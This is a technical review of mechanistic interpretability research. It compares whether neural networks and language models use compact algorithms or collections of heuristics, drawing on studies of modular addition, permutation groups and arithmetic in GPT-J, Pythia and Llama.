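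In the trained network, the neurons' own basis generally gave the lowest scores. Rotations did well in the early layers but much worse in the third. That drop would suggest that the two equalities were no longer present there in usable form. But the complex maps scored almost perfectly in all three layers. So a researcher's conclusion about where the network stores its intermediate results would depend on the type of map.

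With the most complex maps, even a network with random weights scored over 80%. The theorem doesn't apply to such a network because it can't do the task, yet it still appeared to follow the algorithm fairly well. Another algorithm, which copied the first list and computed everything else in a single step, was harder to fit and stayed near 50% with every type of map. Further tests suggested that the maps were still too simple to fit this algorithm.

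The group found the same problem in Pythia, a family of language models, on the task of completing a sentence about two people with the right name. The proposed algorithm checks the order in which the names appear and picks the one that should come next. Of the four models tested, only the two larger ones learned the task, but complex maps aligned all four with the algorithm almost perfectly before training, when their weights were still random. In the largest model, with 410 million parameters, a complex map scored almost perfectly throughout training, even before the model could do the task. Scores from rotations rose roughly as the model's performance did.

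The complex maps generalised to new combinations of familiar names, but failed on sentences with names that hadn't appeared in their training. They had presumably learned how to handle particular names rather than where the model represents the order of names. Testing a map on new material, and not just new combinations of familiar material, is therefore a useful safeguard.

### Putnam's rock and Chalmers's reply

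In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam raised a similar problem about ordinary physical objects. He argued that any such object implements every finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states. A rock, for example, is in a slightly different physical state at each moment. Suppose an automaton goes through the states A, B, A. If we let the rock's states at the first and third moments stand for A and its state at the second stand for B, the rock has gone through the same sequence.

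David Chalmers replied that this map covers only what the rock actually did. To implement a computation, he argued, an object must also be disposed to do the right thing in other circumstances. It must also have separate parts that correspond to the parts of the computation and affect one another in the same pattern.

Interchange interventions meet Chalmers's demand about other circumstances because they test what a network would do if its activity were different. The theorem still gives a result close to Putnam's because its maps can form "parts" from any reversible mixture of the neurons in a layer. The proof would fail if each part had to be a separate group of neurons. Chalmers's reply therefore works for networks only if there is a reason to treat some parts as the real ones, which is again the question of basis. Geiger and colleagues think the most promising way to decide which maps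 to allow is to look at prediction and generalisation.

### Restricting the maps

The most direct response is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. This blocks the proof, and it makes sense if networks store information along straight directions, but there is good evidence that they don't always do so. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Allowing only simple maps could miss an algorithm that uses such a representation, while a looser rule risks finding algorithms that aren't there. Sutter and colleagues say they know of no principled way to make this trade-off.

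Simple maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" based on whether the subject is singular. They add a neuron that records whether the subject is "man" or "woman" and connects to nothing else, so it can't affect the output. A map can still use a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls the verb.

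Suppose the extra neuron is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and the verb direction is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. If a researcher takes a sentence about a man and replaces its activity along the halfway direction with the activity from a sentence about a woman, both coordinates rise by 3. The verb direction goes from −1 to 2, so the model chooses "are". The subject's gender appears to control the verb, although the model never uses gender to choose the verb.

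The group also found such "parasite features" in real language models performing grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that a faithful explanation must match the network's behavior under interventions, but that such a match doesn't guarantee faithfulness, even with linear maps.

### Adding criteria or accepting several explanations

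Méloux and colleagues consider further requirements for an explanation. In their experiments, preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation, and they doubt that an extra neuron is a good reason to reject a quite different algorithm. They think it is more promising to require that an explanation account for all of the network's states and justify anything it leaves out, or to test it against several independent criteria. In the gender example, checking whether the extra neuron connects to anything would be enough to show that the explanation is false, but real networks rarely contain a part that is so clearly inactive.

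They also discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. In an earlier dispute, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned that an intervention can work by activating a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues answered that the explanation could still predict and control the network's behaviour. Someone who wants to predict or control the network can use whichever explanation is more convenient, but the reply doesn't help anyone who wants to know how the network normally produces its answers.

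The March 2026 paper on equivalent interpretations starts from the premise that many algorithms can fit one circuit. It defines two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can check every network, so the method compares samples. It makes variants of the two networks being compared by altering components that don't affect the task, then tests whether a network's internal activity resembles that of its own variants more than that of the other network's variants. If it doesn't, the two networks get a high "congruity" score, up to 1.

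The paper tests this on six hand-written procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. Each procedure had 100 networks, all at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same procedure, averaged 0.43 between different sorting procedures, and averaged only 0.01 between sorting and counting. The method therefore detected degrees of similarity that a programmer would recognise. However, some of the similarity between networks with the same procedure may arise because all 100 were derived from the same hand-written network.

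On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, congruity averaged 0.73 within one family of language models, 0.92 within another, and 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

The definition of equivalence still depends on which alignment maps are allowed. If every map is allowed, any network can implement any algorithm for its task, and all such algorithms become equivalent. If only one map is allowed and the interpretation is as detailed as the network, the network is equivalent only to itself. The paper leaves the choice of maps to the researcher.

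### The missing comparison with a list of rules

None of these experiments compares a list of heuristics with a compact algorithm. Méloux and colleagues compared logical formulas for very small functions. The Pythia and equality experiments tested short algorithms one at a time, and the 2026 paper compared sorting with counting, both compact algorithms. The results show that the interchange test often fails to distinguish between algorithms, but they are not direct evidence of how often it would fail to distinguish an algorithm from a bag of heuristics.

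Researchers could use the test for this, because a list of rules also has variables they can change. For example, they could test a network against both the school method of adding numbers below 100 and the exact case split by last digit and approximate size.

Let the base be 36 + 47, for which both methods give 83, and the source be 32 + 43, whose units add up to 5 with no carry. If we copy the result for the units from the source, the school method adds the tens of the base, 3 and 4, and gives 75. The case split keeps the base's range of 80–88 and gives 85, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

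This would be evidence about a real network only if the researcher chose the map without looking at the answer to the swap, for example by training the map on some pairs of numbers and testing it on others. With an unrestricted map, the researcher could get either 75 or 85 from the same network.

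## Experiments on networks trained to add on a circle

Yip and colleagues studied networks trained on modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number *p*. On a clock face, *p* is 12, so five hours after ten is three, the remainder when 15 is divided by 12. The task suits the dispute about heuristics because researchers know the function exactly, can run a small network on every possible input, and can test rival accounts on one another's trained networks. Several groups have studied the weights of such networks closely since 2023, and they have disagreed about how many algorithms they found.

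### The Clock procedure

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition with *p* = 113. The network represents each number *a* by the cosine and sine of the angle 2π*ka*/*p*. Researchers call such a pair a Fourier feature. The whole number *k* is its frequency, the number of times the angle goes round the circle as *a* runs from 0 to *p*.

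The network then combines the features of the two inputs to get those of their sum, using identities from school trigonometry such as

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

It does this for a few frequencies at once, and gives each possible answer *c* a score:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{k} \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer. For wrong answers, the cosines at different frequencies tend to cancel. Later researchers named this procedure the Clock.

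The network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The formula, with one fitted weight for each frequency, accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. The loss, a measure of error, fell to about a fifth of its original value when the formula's scores replaced the network's. Removing these five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly.

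The network didn't start out with this procedure. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and at first it got only those right, as a table of stored answers would. It began to handle unseen pairs only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Nanda and colleagues tracked memorisation and the Clock procedure separately by removing either the five frequencies or everything else. They found that the Clock procedure had been growing alongside the memorised answers for some time, and that the sudden improvement came when a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. For part of its training, the network therefore contained both a mechanism that stored answers and a separate one that computed them.

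### Three weak votes or one formula

A smaller case shows why the finished network is harder to classify. Suppose a network adds modulo *p* = 13 using frequencies 1, 3 and 4 with equal weight. For 9 + 8, the right answer is 4, and the highest-scoring wrong answers score as follows.

| Answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 3 | Frequency 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.89 | 0.12 | −0.35 | 0.65 |
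| 1 or 7 | 0.12 | −0.35 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| 0 or 8 | −0.35 | 0.89 | 0.12 | 0.65 |

The other six answers all score −1.15. Each frequency alone barely separates the right answer, which scores 1, from two wrong answers that score 0.89. Those two wrong answers are different for each frequency, so adding the three scores puts the right answer 2.35 ahead of its closest competitors. The size of this lead depends on the frequencies chosen. With frequencies 1, 2 and 3, some wrong answers would score well on more than one frequency, and the best of them would total 1.57.

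One can equally call this network three heuristics or one formula. It fits the first description because it has three independent parts with no order among them, each gives a weak preference, and the answer comes from adding up their effects. Without frequency 3, the other two still produce the correct answer, with a lead of about 1. The network can also be called one formula because the parts differ only in the value of *k*.

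In exact arithmetic, a single frequency always picks the right answer, so each "heuristic" is already a correct procedure. The usual contrast between heuristics and guarantees therefore doesn't settle the question. But a single frequency gives only a small margin, which shrinks as *p* grows. At *p* = 113, the right answer scores only 0.0015 higher than the next-best one, and a little noise in the network's activity could reverse their order. The extra frequencies make the procedure reliable despite noise, much as averaging several readings does for an accurate but noisy instrument.

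### The Pizza procedure

The Clock has to multiply a quantity that depends on *a* by one that depends on *b*, which a transformer can do with its attention weights. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) held attention constant, so that the network could only average the two inputs. With *p* = 59, they found a different procedure.

Each number is still a point on a circle. The network takes the midpoint between *a* and *b*, which lies inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by identifying which line the midpoint is near. The method is named after the regions around these lines, which look like slices of a pizza.

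The midpoint's direction corresponds to half the angle of the sum, and the network has to double it. It can do this approximately with absolute values, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*, and ReLU units can easily compute absolute values. The integral that Yip and colleagues later found explains how hundreds of neurons do this doubling together. The resulting score is

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{k} \left|\cos\left(\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\right)\right| \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

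The second factor is the same as in the Clock. The first depends on how far apart the two inputs are. It is close to zero when they lie on opposite sides of the circle, because the vector from the centre to their midpoint is then very short.

In the example with *p* = 13, 9 + 8 and 5 + 12 both equal 17, so the answer to both should be 4. At frequency 1, the first factor is 0.97 for 9 and 8, which are neighbours on the circle, but only 0.12 for 5 and 12, which are nearly opposite. The right answer's lead over the next-highest answer is therefore 0.11 for 9 + 8 but only 0.014 for 5 + 12. At frequency 4, 5 and 12 are close together and the factor is 0.89. With all three frequencies, the right answer to 5 + 12 scores 1.36 and the next-highest answer scores 0.67.

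Two measurements distinguish the procedures. Distance irrelevance, which runs from 0 to 1, is low if the right answer's score depends on the difference between the inputs, as it does in the Pizza. It was 0.17 in the network with constant attention and 0.85 in the one with ordinary attention. Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly the scores respond to small changes in the network's codes for *a* and *b*. The Pizza uses only the average of the two codes, so the responses should match. They were 99% alike in the network with constant attention and 33% alike in the one with ordinary attention.

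The group also kept one circle at a time and discarded the rest of each number's code. The Pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variation in the first network's scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. With its main circle alone, that network got 32.8% of sums right and failed completely at particular distances between the inputs. With three circles, it got 91.4% right. Adding three more, placed so that they worked best on the pairs where the first three did worst, raised accuracy to 100%, although those three alone got only 16.7% right.

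This network fits the usual idea of a bag of heuristics better than the Clock does. It runs several imperfect copies of one procedure in parallel, and each copy makes its own systematic errors, which the other copies compensate for. But the errors also follow a formula, so someone who knows a circle's frequency can predict which pairs the copy using that circle will get wrong, without a list of exceptions.

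Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention continuously between the two designs. The trained networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as attention grew stronger, and wider networks switched at a higher attention strength. They suggested that networks near the boundary might use the Clock for some circles and the Pizza for others. In that case, there would be no single answer to which algorithm the whole network uses, though there could still be one for each circle.

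Many networks also fell outside both groups. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, met Zhong and colleagues' strict test for circular codes. In others, the codes formed lines or more complicated curves, which they left for later study. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. That is a fair summary of the networks that researchers have explained, but given the 2023 counts, it may not hold for every network that learns the task.

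### Approximate cosets

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out one algorithm. It bases its account of that algorithm on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets a number be identified by its remainders. Among the whole numbers from 0 to 90, for example, only 10 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. One can therefore add two numbers modulo 91 by adding them modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately, then finding the number in that range that fits both results.

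Numbers that leave the same remainder form a coset. Modulo 12, the numbers 1, 4, 7 and 10 form a coset because they all leave 1 when divided by 3. A wave with frequency 4 has the same height at all four. The theorem doesn't help with a prime such as 13, which can't be split into smaller factors. But a wave with frequency 4 on 13 numbers repeats every 3.25 steps, so if it peaks at 4, it is still high at 1 and 7. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Its members are near one another if you go round the circle in steps of a suitable size, which is three in this example.

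They found that a typical neuron in the first layer adds a wave in *a* to a wave in *b*, both with the same frequency *f*:

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi f(a-s_A)}{n}\right) + \cos\left(\frac{2\pi f(b-s_B)}{n}\right)$$

Here *n* is the modulus, and *s*_A and *s*_B are the inputs at which the two waves peak. If the total is positive, the neuron raises the scores of *s*_A + *s*_B and other answers in the same approximate coset.

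Taken alone, such a neuron is a heuristic. With *n* = 13, *f* = 4 and peaks at 9 and 8, its rule is roughly "if *a* is 6, 9 or 12 and *b* is 5, 8 or 11, the answer is probably 1, 4 or 7". The rule can be wrong. For 12 + 11, the right answer is 10, but the neuron responds strongly and gives 4 a vote of 1 and 10 a vote of only 0.57, so other neurons have to outvote it for the network to answer correctly.

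The proposed algorithm is a template with three steps: choosing a few frequencies, using each to find which approximate coset contains the answer, and picking the number that best fits all of these cosets. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a standard graph search method, which programmers can implement with different data structures. In Seiller's ordering, the Clock and the Pizza would both refine the template, so they can differ and still share an algorithm.

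A loose enough template would fit anything, but this one excludes some networks, such as one that stored unrelated answers, and it made predictions. One concerned the number of frequencies. If a network picks *m* frequencies at random, then with probability at least *ρ* the right answer leads every rival by more than *δm*, provided that

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

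For *n* = 113, four frequencies give at least a 50% chance of a lead above 0.4, which is over 250 times the lead from a single frequency. A modulus a hundred times larger needs only eight. McCracken and colleagues trained networks on moduli of very different sizes and found that the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. They also predicted that networks would tend to learn exact cosets where these exist. With a modulus of 66, which is not prime, every architecture they tried learned the corresponding frequencies more often than others.

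They also tested the neuron model by replacing neurons' activity with fitted waves. In ordinary networks of up to four layers, they could do this for every neuron and keep perfect accuracy. In transformers it worked for the first layer, but later layers also contained waves in the sum *a* + *b*, so the fit needed extra terms.

A network with one hidden layer that receives each number as a label, without a learned code, uses every available frequency. Adding a layer or a learned code sharply reduces the number of frequencies, and the researchers don't know why. The theorem also doesn't determine how many neurons each frequency needs.

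### Whether the two procedures still differ

Most of the same researchers made a stronger claim in December 2025, in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues). They argued that the two designs learn nearly the same thing even at a fine level, and that the textbook Clock doesn't arise in practice. They took trained networks from Zhong and colleagues' own collection, grouped the neurons by frequency, and looked at each group's input as a single shape. In both the supposed Clock and the Pizza, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation, and the points filled a disc, as midpoints between points on a circle would, whereas a true Clock would put them on the rim.

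A third kind of network received the two codes side by side rather than added together. Describing its neurons took four dimensions, and they formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Flattening the torus in a particular way gives the disc, so the group treats all these networks as doing the same calculation while keeping different amounts of the information.

The claim that the Clock cannot occur follows from a theorem that assumes every neuron's input is a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*. The Clock requires a product of the two, so the assumption nearly rules it out from the start, and the claim depends on how well the assumption fits trained networks. It fits well, but in networks with ordinary attention some neurons have an extra term that depends on *a* + *b*. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe this attention as a weak source of the nonlinearity that a Clock would need. They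 also measured what goes into the neurons, whereas Nanda's group measured what comes out, and a ReLU unit can turn a sum of waves into an output that contains products.

The group compared 703 networks of each design, using a distance that is zero when two collections of measurements have the same distribution. For the inputs at which neurons respond most strongly, the distance was 0.03 between constant and ordinary attention, and 0.20 between constant attention and the side-by-side design. For gradient symmetricity, one of the two measures from 2023, the corresponding distances were 0.78 and 1.35. The 0.78 is too large to count as no difference and is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, the individual networks overlap, and neither of the 2023 measures always distinguishes the designs.

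So the data support a difference of degree within one family of algorithms better than two unrelated algorithms or a single one. To predict which sums will fail after damage to a circle, we still need to know how strongly that network depends on the distance between its inputs.

The family may extend beyond these designs. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained an image-generating network on pictures of the numbers and found that the network also encodes the numbers as periodic features and combines them using trigonometric identities.

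### Combining permutations

A similar dispute arose over a harder task, combining shuffles of five objects. There are 120 ways to shuffle five objects, and doing one shuffle after another always has the same effect as a single shuffle from the 120. Mathematicians call a collection a group if it has this sort of combining rule and every step can be undone. Modular addition is another example.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed a single algorithm for all finite groups. It uses representation theory, which assigns a matrix to each member of a group so that multiplying two members' matrices gives the matrix of their combination. On their account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and scores each possible answer by comparing its matrix with the product. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the algorithm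 becomes the Clock. In a network trained on the 120 shuffles of five items, two patterns predicted by the theory explained 84.8% of the variation in the output scores.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks in the same way and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. Instead, they found neurons that check whether a given object can end up in a given final place. Such a neuron adds two numbers, one for the middle place where the first shuffle puts the object and one for the middle place from which the second shuffle fills the final place. The five possible middle places have the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for one shuffle, and the same numbers with opposite signs for the other, so the sum is zero exactly when the two middle places match. If the sum isn't zero, the object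 cannot end up in that final place, and the neuron (or a partner with the signs reversed) lowers the score of every answer that puts it there. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pairing of object and final place, are enough to identify any shuffle.

This looks like a bag of elimination rules, whereas Chughtai and colleagues had described a single algebraic procedure. Stander and colleagues tested their own account on 128 networks. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, and reversing both left it at 100%, as expected if the network relies on the two contributions cancelling. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which lets each neuron detect a failure to cancel in either direction, reduced the loss.

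Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both earlier teams had seen part of the same structure. If four objects sit at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, every shuffle of the objects corresponds to a rotation or reflection that carries the corners onto one another. The matrix for that movement contains the same information as the list of where each corner goes. The same is true of five objects placed at five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. The weights from an input to a neuron depend on where each shuffle sends one of these points. They are therefore built from the entries of the matrix, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed, and are constant across all shuffles that send the object at that point to the same place, as Stander and colleagues had observed.

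The combined account explained why networks learn one of the representations much more often than another that uses matrices of the same size, a difference that had puzzled the first group. Wu and colleagues showed that the common one needs a set of only five points, and therefore at least 25 neurons, one for each pair of points. The rare one needs ten points and at least 100 neurons.

Wu and colleagues then turned the rival explanations into compact proofs of accuracy for 100 networks trained on the 120 shuffles. Proofs based on the coset explanation alone guaranteed no accuracy for any network. Proofs based on the combined explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks, in about a third of the time it takes to check every input. For most of the others, they guaranteed no accuracy. The team found that many of these networks really did depart from its explanation, for example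 by leaving out some of the pairs of points.

The earlier intervention tests were less able to distinguish a correct explanation from an incorrect one. When Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network with one hidden layer for which the coset explanation could not be right, the results still supported that explanation. Sutter and colleagues later proved that matching interventions have this weakness in general.

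McCracken and colleagues expect to find approximate cosets in networks trained on any group. Their evidence comes only from modular addition and, through Stander's work, from permutations. The coset description of the permutation networks left out how the neurons fit together, so finding cosets in other networks would not by itself fully explain them.

### Multiplication and the choice of basis

Modular multiplication shows how much these successes depended on knowing which basis to try. Networks learn the task well, but their Fourier features use almost every frequency, rather than a few like the five Nanda found. In 2024, *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* said that exact analysis beyond addition would be difficult because not every operation has a known analytical algorithm. The findings suggested that networks use a messier method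 for multiplication than for addition.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the mess to how researchers had described the network. Modulo 13, every number from 1 to 12 is a power of 2, so one can replace each number with its exponent, called its discrete logarithm. Multiplying numbers then means adding their exponents modulo 12. For example, modulo 13, 9 is 2^8 and 5 is 2^9. The exponents add up to 17, which is 5 modulo 12, and 2^5 = 32 is 6 modulo 13. Multiplying directly gives the same answer, since 9 × 5 = 45 is also 6 modulo 13.

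If researchers order the numbers by their exponents before looking for waves, a few frequencies are enough to describe the weights, the neurons fall into clear groups, and the network turns out to add on a circle. Someone who analyzed the same weights without reordering the numbers could have reported a large collection of small, irregular contributions.

Discrete logarithms supplied the short description of a network trained to multiply, and Fourier analysis, the Chinese Remainder Theorem and representation theory supplied the others. Mathematicians knew about all of these long before the networks were trained, so researchers knew what to look for. They still had to discover that the networks used them, and the predictions about the numbers of frequencies and neurons could have failed. Othello has no comparable theory to suggest how to order a list of pattern neurons so that it might become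 a formula.

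## Studies of addition in language models

A general language model learns arithmetic from the text it is trained to predict, and its neurons have many other uses. Researchers can still look inside it for known procedures, as they did with networks trained only on modular addition. Two teams did so between October 2024 and February 2025, partly on the same models. One reported a bag of heuristics, and the other the Clock procedure.

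### Neurons that respond to number patterns

Nikankin and colleagues examined four models with no special training in arithmetic: Meta's Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, and the older Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Their prompts used numbers from 0 to 300 and covered addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Their main figures are for Llama3-8B.

They found the circuit by activation patching, using the score described earlier. Each layer of these models has attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another, and a block of neurons. Just six heads were enough for addition. The most important ones copied the two numbers and the operator to the position of the equals sign. There, neurons in the second half of the model raised its score for the right answer.

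To check the circuit, the team fixed everything outside it at its average and calculated its faithfulness:

$$F = \frac{NL(\text{circuit}) - NL(\text{nothing})}{NL(\text{model}) - NL(\text{nothing})}$$

NL is the right answer's score divided by the highest score of any answer, and "nothing" means that every component is at its average. Faithfulness averaged 0.96 over the four operations. This isn't the proportion of problems the circuit gets right, because NL can be high even when the answer is wrong. For example, if the right answer scores 19 and a wrong one scores 20, the model answers wrongly but NL is 0.95.

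About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the total, were enough for high faithfulness, which gave 3,200 neurons for each operation. The team plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers and found recognisable patterns. One neuron responded to subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and another to additions in which both numbers leave remainder 2 when divided by 5. The team used these plots to list possible rules, based on ranges, remainders, digit patterns, equal operands and, for division, small sets of answers.

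A program then matched neurons to rules. For a rule that covered *k* prompts, it took the *k* prompts on which a neuron was most active and labelled the neuron with the rule if the rule covered at least 60% of them. For rules about the answer, it instead ranked prompts by the neuron's activation multiplied by its effect on the right answer's score. A neuron could have several labels, and 91% of the neurons received at least one.

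The 0.6 threshold is much stricter for some rules than for others. Half of the addition prompts start with an even number, so a neuron whose activation didn't depend on whether that number was even would still have an overlap of about 0.5 with the rule "the first number is even". But only 16% of the prompts have a sum between 250 and 300, so an overlap of 0.6 with that rule shows strong selectivity. The team chose 0.6 by estimating false matches by hand, without knowing the correct labels in advance.

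Two ablation experiments tested whether the labelled neurons affected the model's answers. In one, the team switched off every neuron with a given label and tested the model on 200 prompts it had previously answered correctly, 100 that fitted the label's rule and 100 that didn't. Accuracy on the fitting prompts fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and by less on the others. The team said it didn't fall further because some neurons missed prompts that their rule covered, and because other rules also contributed to the answer on each prompt.

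The other experiment switched off neurons whose rules fitted a given prompt. In all four models, this lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules didn't fit. In Pythia, switching off 25 fitting neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training the team examined. The rules emerged gradually, and the team found no sign of an earlier, separate mechanism like the memorised answers in Nanda's network.

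Nikankin and colleagues also compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The prompts it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, so a shortage of rules didn't explain the errors. But the matching neurons raised the right answer's score slightly less on those prompts.

They concluded that the models use "neither robust algorithms nor memorization" but a combination of many simple rules. They acknowledged that their categories of rule were human ones that might not match the models' own, and that models that read numbers one digit at a time might work differently. The experiments give good evidence that these neurons help with the sums they respond to. However, the lookahead adder would pass the same kind of test, because removing one of its 28 checks harms only the sums that need it. The ablations therefore don't rule out a single procedure that generates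 the rules.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and did most of the detailed work on GPT-J.

In GPT-J's activity, they found one part that rises steadily with the number and others that repeat with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. They modelled the activity for a number *a* as a matrix times this list:

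$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right] \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

The list has nine entries, one for a straight line and two for each of four Fourier features, which are circles. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark also call the version with four circles a helix. The number 36 shares a position with 6, 16 and every other number ending in 6 on the circle with period 10, and with all even numbers on the circle with period 2. The linear part distinguishes 36 from 136, which has the same position on all four circles.

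To test whether GPT-J uses this code, they took a sum, changed its first number, and ran the model on the changed sum. During the run, they replaced the activity for the changed number with the fitted helix for the original number. If the helix keeps the information GPT-J uses to add, the score of the original sum's answer should rise. They compared the helix with the real activity and with other summaries of it.

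| Activity put in place of the first number's | Largest rise in the original answer's score |
|---|---|
| Real activity from the original sum | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| Nine directions in which activity varies most | 6.13 |
| Polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix also did well on numbers left out of the fit, while a helix fitted to the numbers in a scrambled order had no useful effect. Removing the helix directions did about as much damage as removing all of the number's activity. On three other tasks, including dividing by 5 and multiplying by 1.5, the nine directions of greatest variation did better than the helix, so the model's representation of numbers probably contains more than the helix captures.

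Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that GPT-J adds by the Clock procedure, which gets the angles for a sum from the angles for the two numbers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices that represent the two numbers to the end of the prompt. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and neurons in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. In some layers, a helix for the sum with nine parameters reproduced the effect of the layer's activity better than the 27 directions along which that activity varied most.

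They then found that about 1% of GPT-J's neurons, 4,587 in all, were enough for it to get 80% of the prompts right when the rest were fixed at their average values. They modelled the input to each neuron as a combination of linear and periodic functions of *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*, with the same four periods. Replacing the real inputs with the fitted ones kept about 75% of the performance. Each fit has up to 27 parameters, so this description, like the one Yip and colleagues gave of their network, combines a short general formula with a long list of details for particular neurons.

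The team reported that it couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices into one. It suspected that this step uses the trigonometric identity behind the Clock, but didn't find that calculation in the model. This gap matters because a procedure like the Pizza would also produce waves in the sum, with strengths that depended on how far apart the two numbers were. The evidence that the model's inputs and output are helices is stronger than the evidence that it uses the Clock in particular.

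Kantamneni and Tegmark also said that the Clock might be one of several methods the models use together. In Llama3.1-8B, the helix for the sum explained less of the model's behaviour than in the other two models. They noted that the neurons Nikankin and colleagues had plotted in Llama3-8B looked different from those in GPT-J, and thought Llama probably used a modified procedure.

### The two models that both teams studied

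GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B are in both studies, but the teams tested them in different conditions.

| | Nikankin and colleagues | Kantamneni and Tegmark |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers added | 0 to 300 | 0 to 99 |
| Prompt | The sum alone | The sum after "Output ONLY a number." |
| GPT-J's accuracy | 23% | 80.5% |
| Pythia's accuracy | 30% | 77.2% |
| Measured at each neuron | Its activation | Its input |
| Described by | Rules from a list | Lines and waves |

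The accuracies aren't comparable, because the instruction alone made a large difference. Only about 11% of the sums in the first column have both numbers below 100. In GPT-J, the linear part of the code also jumps at 100, and Kantamneni and Tegmark inferred that the model represents three-digit numbers differently. The bag of heuristics may therefore describe these models mostly on hard sums, and the helix on easier ones.

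Both teams found that attention heads bring the numbers to the end of the prompt, that neurons in later layers produce the answer, and that a small fraction of neurons is enough to do so. Nikankin and colleagues could read the answer in GPT-J's activity from layer 17 onwards, which is close to where Kantamneni and Tegmark think the model builds the helix for the sum. Neither study reports how many GPT-J neurons both studies selected.

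Nikankin and colleagues repeated only some of their tests on these two models. They found a circuit, a small set of important neurons, and the expected effect when they switched off neurons that fitted a prompt. The 0.96 faithfulness, the 91% of neurons with labels, and the 29-point drop are for Llama3-8B, so they are not directly comparable with the 75% for GPT-J.

GPT-J's errors are compatible with both accounts. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were ten too low and 27.9% were ten too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether the model was failing to carry, but answers ten too low were no more common when the last digits required a carry. They attributed the errors to how later neurons read the helix, because the scores of possible answers rise and fall with a period of ten. The case split with size blocks ten wide makes the same kind of error.

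### How a wave can look like a rule

The two accounts may describe the same neurons. This is an inference from the form of the helix code, and neither study tested it.

Suppose a neuron's input is cos(π*a*), a wave with period 2 that equals 1 if *a* is even and −1 if *a* is odd. If the neuron responds only to positive input, a researcher who plots its activation will see a detector for even numbers. Similarly, a wave with period 10 that peaks at 3 can produce a detector for numbers ending in 3 if the neuron responds only near the peak.

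A range rule needs the linear part as well. Let *s* be the sum of two numbers below 100, and suppose a neuron's input is

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi(s-162)}{100}\right) + \frac{s}{100}$$

If the neuron responds only when this exceeds 2.2, it responds to exactly the sums from 150 to 180.

| Sum | Wave | Linear part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.62 |
| 149 | 0.68 | 1.49 | 2.17 |
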